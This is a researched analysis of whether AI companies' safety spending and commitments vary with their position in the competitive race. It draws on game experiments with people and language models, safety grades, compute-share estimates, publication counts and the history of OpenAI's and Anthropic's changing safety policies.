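Players have good reason to copy their rivals in this game. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out which of four simple strategies are stable when players can respond to each other. Always playing safe is never stable, because a rival can open with one unsafe move, play safe from then on, and finish half a step ahead with the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the highest of the three, that rival would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if both had always played safe. At that maximum, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy,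 while at the two lower maximums only the strategies that open with an unsafe move are stable. Real players did not make this switch and were as unsafe at 90% as at 60%.

### Leaders who took more risks to get ahead

Pham and colleagues calculate that winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who make more of them tend to end up ahead. The difference therefore doesn't mean that winning made players reckless.

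The same problem affects any comparison of real AI companies. Suppose a reckless company plays unsafe 90% of the time when it is behind and 80% when it is ahead, while a cautious company does so 30% and 20% of the time. The reckless company will usually lead. An observer will then see the leader playing unsafe 80% of the time and the follower 30%, and may conclude that leads make companies less safe, even though a lead makes each company safer.

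In the online race, all players started level, so any lead depended partly on the player's own choices. The analysis accounts for each player's previous move and, in some versions, their first move, but this only partly solves the problem. A fair test would give a head start to randomly chosen players.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the race against copies of themselves. The main comparison covered seven models, and their rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds varied widely. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People played unsafe 56% of the time by the same measure, and GPT-5.4-nano was the closest to them at 54%.

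Each model also played in a much narrower range of ways than people did, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequences of moves and positions and found eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano kept to three in 95% of its games. Claude Opus 5 kept to two, both of which begin with a safe move by each player. Opus also played unsafe almost every time under the 10% maximum and almost never under the 90% maximum. This is close to the strategy the payoffs favor, while people's play was far from it.

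The models also responded to the race differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano, the size of the gap was the best predictor, and the rival's last move had little predictive value.

In a second set of races, three to five companies competed, all run by copies of one of two small OpenAI models. In some races, the prompt included a persona for each company's executive, which was a sentence describing the executive's attitude to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves by rank. Companies tied for first count as leaders.

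| Model and persona | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 84% | 85% | 87% |

With no persona, GPT-5-nano behaved as race models predict, with the leaders the safest and the last-placed companies the least safe. With a risk-seeking persona, the order reversed. Pham and colleagues suspect that the selection problem described above caused the reversal, because when a model often plays unsafe, its most reckless companies end up in the top rank. GPT-5.4-nano barely responded to rank.

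The persona had a much larger effect than rank. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The parallel with directors, who also receive instructions about what to care about, is limited because developers train language models to follow instructions and none of the personas mentioned shareholders.

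The number of companies had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would lead one to expect a steady rise, but this is a poor test of it because adding companies also changed the payoffs, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

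It is also unclear how well some of the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Much stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 may well do better. For understanding how companies behave, these results are safest to use as a warning that similar averages can hide different behavior, since GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly but played differently.

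### Intelligence Rising

The online race leaves out most of what a chief executive deals with, including governments, negotiations and products. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise, includes much of this. Players act as political leaders, technology executives and their advisers, and "try to emulate how these actors might behave", according to a description of the exercise by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. There are typically four teams, representing governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

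*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game. Each turn, teams divided a limited number of AI researchers between advancing the technology and turning it into products. Dice rolls decided whether projects succeeded. Teams could work in public or in secret, and they negotiated with each other before acting. The game also kept a score for "world chaos", which rose when AI destabilised society, so unlike the online race, it included harm to outsiders.

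Even in those early games, Avin and colleagues noticed that players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced technology "with all the resources they can afford to spend on R&D". Players did this when the value of the next advance was unclear, and even after earlier advances had proved dangerous.

The game's three lead facilitators later described 43 games they had observed between 2020 and 2024. Teams playing companies spoke up for safety but put most of their research into capability until the end of the game. Safety concerns never led them to delay the final deployment, the release of an AI system powerful enough to transform the world.

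This result is closer to the claim about AI companies than anything in the online race. A team ready to make the final deployment is in the lead, so leaders made these decisions, at the moment when extra safety work would have mattered most. However, race models predict the same behavior from a leader with a rival close behind, so the result is evidence against these models only to the extent that some of the leads were long.

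A long lead can also be dangerous. Axios reports that players who think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI system. Pausing for safety tests gives rivals more time to attack, a risk that the simpler race models leave out.

Avin and colleagues found that agreements on safety were often necessary for every player to achieve a good outcome, and that players reached them more easily if they started early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. Similarly, players in the online race tended to respond to safe moves with safe moves of their own.

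### How far to trust the role-play

Role-play has a respectable record in forecasting. Avin and colleagues cite research that asked people to predict what the parties to real conflicts would decide. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and argued with each other, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately.

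Whether this carries over to AI companies depends on how well players understand their roles. Avin and colleagues observe that many players had at least some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but that this was not true of technology executives and heads of AI labs. A player who has never run a company may fall back on the stereotype of a ruthless chief executive.

The account of the 43 games has its own weaknesses. The people who ran the games wrote it, and their records cover only 17 games. Any claim that something "never" happened therefore relies on their memory of the other 26. They had spent years developing the exercise to show people the dangers of an AI race, and may have been more likely to remember the games that showed those dangers best.

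The rules also reward winning. In one player's account of a session, a team won outright if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else for one round in military, soft, budget or cyber power. The same player had asked to be China and planned to outmanoeuvre the United States, partly expecting the other participants to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safe. Play of this kind is better evidence of how people behave in games than of how AI companies behave.

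Time limits may also encourage teams to deploy early, because a team that holds back its system for another turn may not get to deploy it before the workshop ends. The online race avoided this problem by not telling players which round was last, but they still chose unsafe development more often than not.

### Racing without shareholders

The volunteers in the online race kept whatever they earned. They had no shareholders, no board and no legal duty to increase anyone's profits, but competing with a rival for a first-place prize was enough for them to play unsafe in 58% of the decisions in the main analysis. If AI companies behave similarly, that alone won't show that fiduciary duty is the cause.

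*Intelligence Rising* provides weaker support for the same point. Its players owed nothing to shareholders either, but some were playing executives, who might. A player who believed that chief executives must maximise profit could have acted accordingly. The government teams are more informative, because Avin and colleagues describe the pursuit of ever more advanced technology as a habit of players in general, and presidents and defence ministers have no shareholders.

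The law could still have an effect, because a duty to shareholders could stop directors from resisting the pressure of a race even when they want to. The volunteers had no such duty and were free to play safe in every round, at the risk of losing a £2 prize.

The online race also did not test safety work that protects only outsiders, where the fiduciary argument is most plausible. Its setbacks destroyed the winner's own earnings and harmed nobody else, so players who were cautious were protecting themselves. A direct test would use a race that could hurt bystanders, with some players risking their own money and others risking the money of investors who could dismiss them. Experiments with real company directors come closer to testing the duty, but they don't involve a race.

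## Safety staff, compute and research, company by company

Company records could test the claim more directly than a game played for £2, but AI companies publish very little about how they divide their resources. The table covers five of the largest developers and Z.ai, a leading Chinese one. The grades and paper counts come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A blank cell means the figure is unknown.

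| Company | Capability rank, June 2026 | Technical safety staff, 2026 | Safety share of R&D compute, July 2026 | Safety share of publications, trend to 2025 | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | Safety grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | | about 6% | falling | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | | | | rising | 28 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | | | | rising slightly | 40 | C (2.01) |
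| Meta | | | | | 9 | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | | 10 or more | | | 0 | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | | | | | 0 | F (0.65) |

The only capability rank comes from an aside in a safety report by the Institute. The Institute, which gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, called Anthropic's Mythos the strongest model at that time but did not rank the other companies by capability.

### Who counts as safety staff

The Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers they had on technical safety teams. Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

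Z.ai's team works on the immediate safety of the company's products, for example by preventing users from persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. Customers will pay for that protection, so the team's size is a poor measure of how much work companies do to protect outsiders.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe at several AI companies might all fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred in total. In her view, investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. But a combined total can't show whether the leader employs a larger share of safety staff than its rivals do.

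Any such share also depends on who is counted as safety staff and whether they are compared with researchers or with all employees. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, 900 of them researchers, 90 alignment researchers would make up 10% of the research staff but only 3% of all employees. Counting another 150 employees who run safeguards and security as safety staff would raise the second figure to 8%.

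Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of effort, because AI systems now do much of the work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also uses software to review its AI agents' actions. The software flags about 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

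### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research had used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. IT之家 reports that the company considers this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. The figure also excludes the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are AI systems that screen for misuse. Including the mixed work could raise the share substantially. If that work used another 10% of R&D compute, for example, the total would be 16%.

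The narrow definition has an advantage for testing the fiduciary argument because it comes closer to isolating safety work that does nothing for a company's products or profits. Some pure safety research may still help reassure customers, though.

Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Safety's share of compute can therefore be far below its share of staff. If a fifth of a company's researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much computing power as a capability researcher, safety gets 5.9% of the compute.

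A single week may also be unusual. Suppose a company's safety teams use 6 units of computing power every week, while its capability teams use 54 in an ordinary week and 94 in a week with a large training run. The safety share would fall from 10% to 6% during the run, even if the company's priorities hadn't changed.

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, 12%, and press reports differ on what it measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of research compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute, in which case it would not measure safety work. Both reports give 6% as safety's overall share.

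Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that the figures came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if such coordination happened. If so, competition is a large part of why the numbers are what they are now, since an agreement between companies would not change their directors' legal duties. However, Anthropic was asking for an agreement, so the claim serves its interests, and nobody has yet been able to test it.

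### Safety in published research

The companies' publication records cover a longer period than any compute figure. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used Google's Gemini, a language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to zero or one and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time. The rounding is crude, because ten titles with a 45% probability each would count as no safety work.

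Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke most, given the company's reputation for focusing on safety. The decline fits the claim that position in the race doesn't matter, since Anthropic had the strongest model by mid-2026 and a longer lead should have made it easier to prioritize safety. But the curves stop at the end of 2025, and they measure what companies choose to announce. Finke suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

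Readers of Finke's post raised more serious problems. The count missed the many safety articles that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. One commenter argued that nobody can answer the question from public data, because leading companies rarely publish research that would help others build better language models. If a company stopped publishing its capability work, its safety share would rise without any new safety research.

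The Future of Life Institute counts papers instead of calculating a share. It started with a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety practices, and extended it to the end of May 2026. The collection includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI. It excludes capability research, studies of hallucination (models making things up) and the technical descriptions that companies release with their models.

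| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

By this measure, Anthropic's safety output nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's fell by a quarter. Finke's trends are the opposite for both companies, but the two sets of findings could both be right. For example, if Anthropic had published 22 pieces of all kinds in 2024 and 60 in 2025, its safety share would have fallen from a half to a third while its safety output rose from 11 to 20.

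A count of published research gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by a large team. It also misses research that a company keeps private, as a company leading the race might do to avoid helping its rivals.

### What the safety grades measure

The Institute had seven experts review evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades into a score between 0 and 4.3. The indicators cover practices, policies and openness, but none measures the share of staff, money or computing power that a company gives to safety, so a company could improve its grade cheaply by publishing better documents.

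Five of the nine companies that the Institute graded answered its survey, and those five took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also counted as an indicator and gave the experts more to credit, so some of the gap between the top and bottom companies may reflect how much they disclosed.

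The grades are also unsuitable for testing the legal half of the claim, because one indicator is the company's legal structure. The Institute explains that in a race, a traditional for-profit structure "may legally compel management to prioritize shareholder returns". Companies can earn credit for being public benefit corporations, so if these companies score higher overall, part of the difference comes from the scoring rule.

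The grades for individual areas are more informative than the overall grade. On current harms, a category that covers users' privacy and models' performance on safety tests, Anthropic received a B- and the other companies ranged from C to F. On existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that people might lose control of, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed.

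This fits the narrower version of the fiduciary argument fairly well. The leading companies do somewhat better on both kinds of safety, but even the best do poorly on safety work that would mostly benefit outsiders. But the same pattern would appear if companies ignored harm to outsiders for ordinary commercial reasons, or if nobody yet knew how to prepare for such systems.

### What a handful of companies can prove

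The overall ranking still fits poorly with the claim that safety has nothing to do with position, because the same companies lead on both. Anthropic had both the strongest model and the highest safety score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Delaney and colleagues had studied alongside Anthropic as the leading companies of 2024, had the next two highest safety scores.

With only five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), though, such a match can easily happen by chance. If the capability ranking were unrelated to safety, Anthropic, which has the best safety score, would still have a one-in-five chance of leading the race.

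A full capability ranking would help only a little. Only one of the 120 possible orders matches the safety ranking exactly, and four more differ from it by a single swap between neighbours. The chance that a random order would match at least that closely is 5 in 120, or 4.2%, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Another nine orders reverse two pairs of companies, and including them raises the chance to 11.7%, so two such disagreements between the rankings would make the result statistically insignificant.

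The result also depends on which companies one includes. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three most capable companies, in any order. The probability that they would also have the three best safety scores by chance is 1 in 10 among five companies, but 1 in 84 among all nine that the Institute graded. Adding Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral makes a chance match about eight times less likely, although the top three stay the same.

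Ranking the five companies by safety papers gives the same order as ranking them by safety grade, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places. Taken alone, this agreement would pass the 5% test. But some of it was built in, because the experts had the paper counts in front of them when they graded the companies.

Even if companies ranked in the same order on capability and safety, the rankings would not show why. Leading companies tend to be richer and face more public scrutiny than those behind them. Anthropic told the Institute that it began as a safety research lab, so it had reasons to invest in safety before it had a lead to protect. Its safety work may also have helped it take the lead, if methods such as training on human feedback improved its products.

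Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A race model could explain this if Meta had gained on its rivals over those months and xAI had lost ground. But without a capability ranking for both dates, new managers, new laws or better paperwork could explain the changes equally well.

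### Growing budgets and flat shares

Leading developers are growing so fast that the share of their resources spent on safety can easily fall while the absolute amount rises. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world.

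Suppose a company's R&D compute triples in a year. If safety research keeps a 6% share, its compute also triples. If its share falls from 10% to 6%, its compute still grows by 80%. The company could then truthfully report its largest safety effort ever, even though critics would be right that safety had become a lower priority.

Which of them has the better argument depends on whether safety work has to grow with the company. If the cost of checking one model for dangerous abilities stays roughly the same as the company grows, the absolute amount matters. A falling share is more worrying if larger training runs create more problems to find and fix. A flat share at a company whose lead was growing would support the claim that position in the race doesn't matter.

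Dollar figures are even rarer than shares. Most of those in the Institute's index are grants to outsiders. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion, but this covers curing diseases as well as protecting society from AI risks. It is also the nonprofit's money, so it is weak evidence of how the company's directors divide the company's budget.

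### How much might be enough

Judging whether a 6% share is too low requires some idea of what a larger share would achieve. In Gan's model of safety research, a lab cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by moving computing power from serving customers to safety. By Anthropic's measure, this raises safety's share of R&D compute from about 9% to 23%, nearly four times Anthropic's 6%. The comparison is rough because Gan draws the line between safety and capability differently from Anthropic.

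*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a more drastic change with invented but plausible figures. In its starting example, a company gives 64% of its total compute to capability research and 4% to research that doesn't advance capability. That 4% is about 6% of R&D compute, close to Anthropic's own estimate. In the proposed slowdown, capability research falls to 19% of total compute and non-capability research rises to 11%, or 37% of R&D compute.

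Much of that rise comes from the smaller denominator. If the company cut capability research to 19% and left the other research at 4%, its share would still rise from 6% to 17% without any extra safety experiments. Dean and Larsen would welcome the cut because their main aim is to slow capability progress. They estimate that limiting capability work to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) by a year.

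In Gan's model a regulator sets the allocation, and Dean and Larsen want companies to slow down together, so neither comparison predicts what a board would choose on its own. A company that gives safety much less than 23% or 37% might be putting its shareholders first, or it might believe the danger is smaller than Gan assumes.

### Disclosures that would settle the question

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each use for research and for serving users. Outsiders could estimate a company's safety compute by multiplying its R&D compute by the share used for safety, but only the companies can supply that share.

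Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that they report it regularly. Each company would divide its computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the result. Dean and Larsen describe how this could work in practice:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
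2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that advance capability and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability group. Larger projects have a higher chance of selection.
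4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample would catch large-scale relabelling but could miss smaller amounts. If capability work made up a fifth of the computing power in the non-capability group, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it, but if it made up a twentieth, the sample would have about a 21% chance of missing it. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures.

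The proposal is designed to limit capability, which makes it less suited to measuring safety spending. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it advances capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend erring in this direction because a company could otherwise relabel its capability research to escape a limit. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI down, but they would understate the amount of safety work.

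Accuracy is also a problem. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would barely affect a capability total of 64%, but it would be larger than the 4% for other research in their example.

A better report for this purpose would put mixed work in its own category and list the number of people on each safety team. It would also separate research on extreme risks from the everyday safeguards that customers pay for, since the fiduciary argument implies different behavior for the two. It would need test results for unreleased models as well, because a company's real lead may be longer or shorter than its public products suggest.

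With such reports, researchers could follow each company over time instead of ranking five companies once. Suppose one company's lead grew or shrank ten times, and its safety share moved in the same direction at least nine of those times. If the two were unrelated and each direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. This would be almost as strong statistical evidence as a perfect match between the rankings of five companies, and fixed differences between companies, such as their founders' values, couldn't explain it. At one change per quarter, collecting the data would take two and a half years.

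## How companies changed their safety commitments during the race

Quarterly figures of that kind don't exist yet, so the best substitute is the public record of what companies promised, rewrote and paused during the race.

| Date | Company | Position at the time | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Clearly ahead | Promised a fifth of its existing compute to alignment | Nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than people |
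| May 2024 | OpenAI | Near the front, with rivals closing in | Disbanded the team that was to use it | Leaders wanted more testing of models in development |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Near the front | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to rivals | Rivals might release risky systems without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Near the front | Dropped its commitment to pause | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in the lead |
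| August 2026 | OpenAI | Close to Anthropic | Announced that it had paused some training | Its newest models posed growing risks |

OpenAI and Anthropic did not cite shareholders or directors' legal duties when they announced the pledge, the 2025 clause, the new Anthropic policy or the pause. This is weak evidence that neither was a reason, since a company that had cut safety work to please investors would probably not say so. But a company that felt legally bound to race would have had a good excuse, similar to the one Hinton offered on Google's behalf, and neither company used it.

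The positions in the table are approximate because outsiders mostly see only the models that companies have released. The selection is also skewed toward striking episodes, since those are the ones that became news. A company that kept spending the same share of its budget on safety through two years of changing leads would be better evidence for the claim, but reporters would be unlikely to cover it. The detailed records also come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are little help in judging how companies further behind, such as Meta or xAI, behave.

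### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI had the strongest public model, GPT-4, and a clear lead. That month, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. OpenAI seemed willing to give up some of its lead for safety research that had little commercial value, since customers weren't asking for a way to control superintelligence.

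OpenAI seems never to have given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it got nothing close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. In a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

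OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount was fixed in July 2023 while OpenAI went on acquiring chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. A quarter of that amount, the 5% reading, would fall to about 0.6% after three years. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year therefore falls short on every reading except the one that left most of the compute to the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before then. OpenAI had also said it expected many other teams to contribute, so some alignment compute may have gone elsewhere in the company.

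It's unclear whether OpenAI's position in the race contributed to the team's shortage of chips. A shrinking lead, an internal power struggle or a promise that nobody meant to keep could each explain it. Five people told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to get chips for it. Another source said that the shortage began in the team's first days, when OpenAI's lead was at its largest. That lead had shrunk by the spring of 2024, when Anthropic and Google had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

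The pledge is more relevant to the legal argument, because OpenAI was still controlled by a nonprofit board with no duty to maximise profit when the pledge failed. Some researchers believed that the company was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, reportedly told the team's other leader, Jan Leike, that the commitment had never been realistic. Investors and employees with shares still had reasons to want products quickly, but safety lost out even without a strict duty to shareholders.

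Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical ways of making later models safe. Testing the next product helps a company release it, so this moved effort toward safety work that pays for itself. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) calls the Mission Alignment team the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, after sixteen months.

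OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). A mission statement is easy to edit, and the team to which OpenAI had pledged compute had already been gone for well over a year, so the new legal form may not explain the change, despite the timing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

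Both companies have since changed their safety rules to account for what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. The company explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

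Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and the condition about overall danger is weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a model that can help criminals build a weapon, a second such model adds less danger because the criminals can already use the first. So the more reckless the rival, the more easily OpenAI can conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would do little harm.

Anthropic made its safety commitments depend, in stages, on what its rivals did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace this change through three versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival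 being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, in 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In the third, in February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its safety commitments. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest protections in place alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

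The company still promises to delay in two situations, which it sets out in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
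- *Everyone is careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first promise comes close to making Armstrong and colleagues' model company policy, because Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety until the lead runs out. As written, this is the opposite of putting resources into capability whether the company is ahead or behind.

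The promise may rarely apply. Rivals keep their strongest models internal, so Anthropic could think it was probably eight months ahead and still lack clear evidence of a lead. The second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. If three of four rivals had excellent protections and the fourth had none, Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

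As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strict protections, which it could relax if rivals were lax. For future dangers, it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the lost commitment than some critics were, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also note that the company could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would have shown directly whether safety spending changed with the company's position in the race.

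Anthropic soon had a visible lead, at least among released or announced models. The Future of Life Institute judged its Mythos model the strongest by early June 2026. The company revised its policy four times between April and July. In one revision, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Another revision dropped the requirement that all employees with regular clearance receive the unredacted reports, and required only that at least 200 receive them. Anthropic's own list of changes includes no new promise to delay and no minimum budget. The lead did not visibly make the rules stricter, though a few months is a short test.

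Google's changes attracted less attention. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the most dangerous capabilities that September and added another set of capability levels in April 2026. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators are involved.

In their clauses about rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to follow a competitor into less safe development, as players in the online race tended to do.

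### Days instead of weeks for testing

The race should affect testing before release more than any other safety work, because each extra week of tests can shorten the company's lead by a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one limited connection to the model with other testers, and quickly used up their allowance.

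Race models predict this if leads have shrunk, and OpenAI's lead was shorter in 2026 than when it released GPT-4. But companies also release models more often now. Suppose a company used to release two models a year and give testers six weeks with each, and now releases eight and gives them one week with each. The testing time per model has fallen by five-sixths, but the total has fallen by only a third, from twelve weeks a year to eight. OpenAI cited more frequent improvements to its models as a reason for using more automated tests. The testers' accounts don't compare companies at different positions in the race, so they can't show whether leaders allow more time than followers.

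Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says the testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily. He told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company's goodwill can't easily insist on another month, however far ahead the company is in the race.

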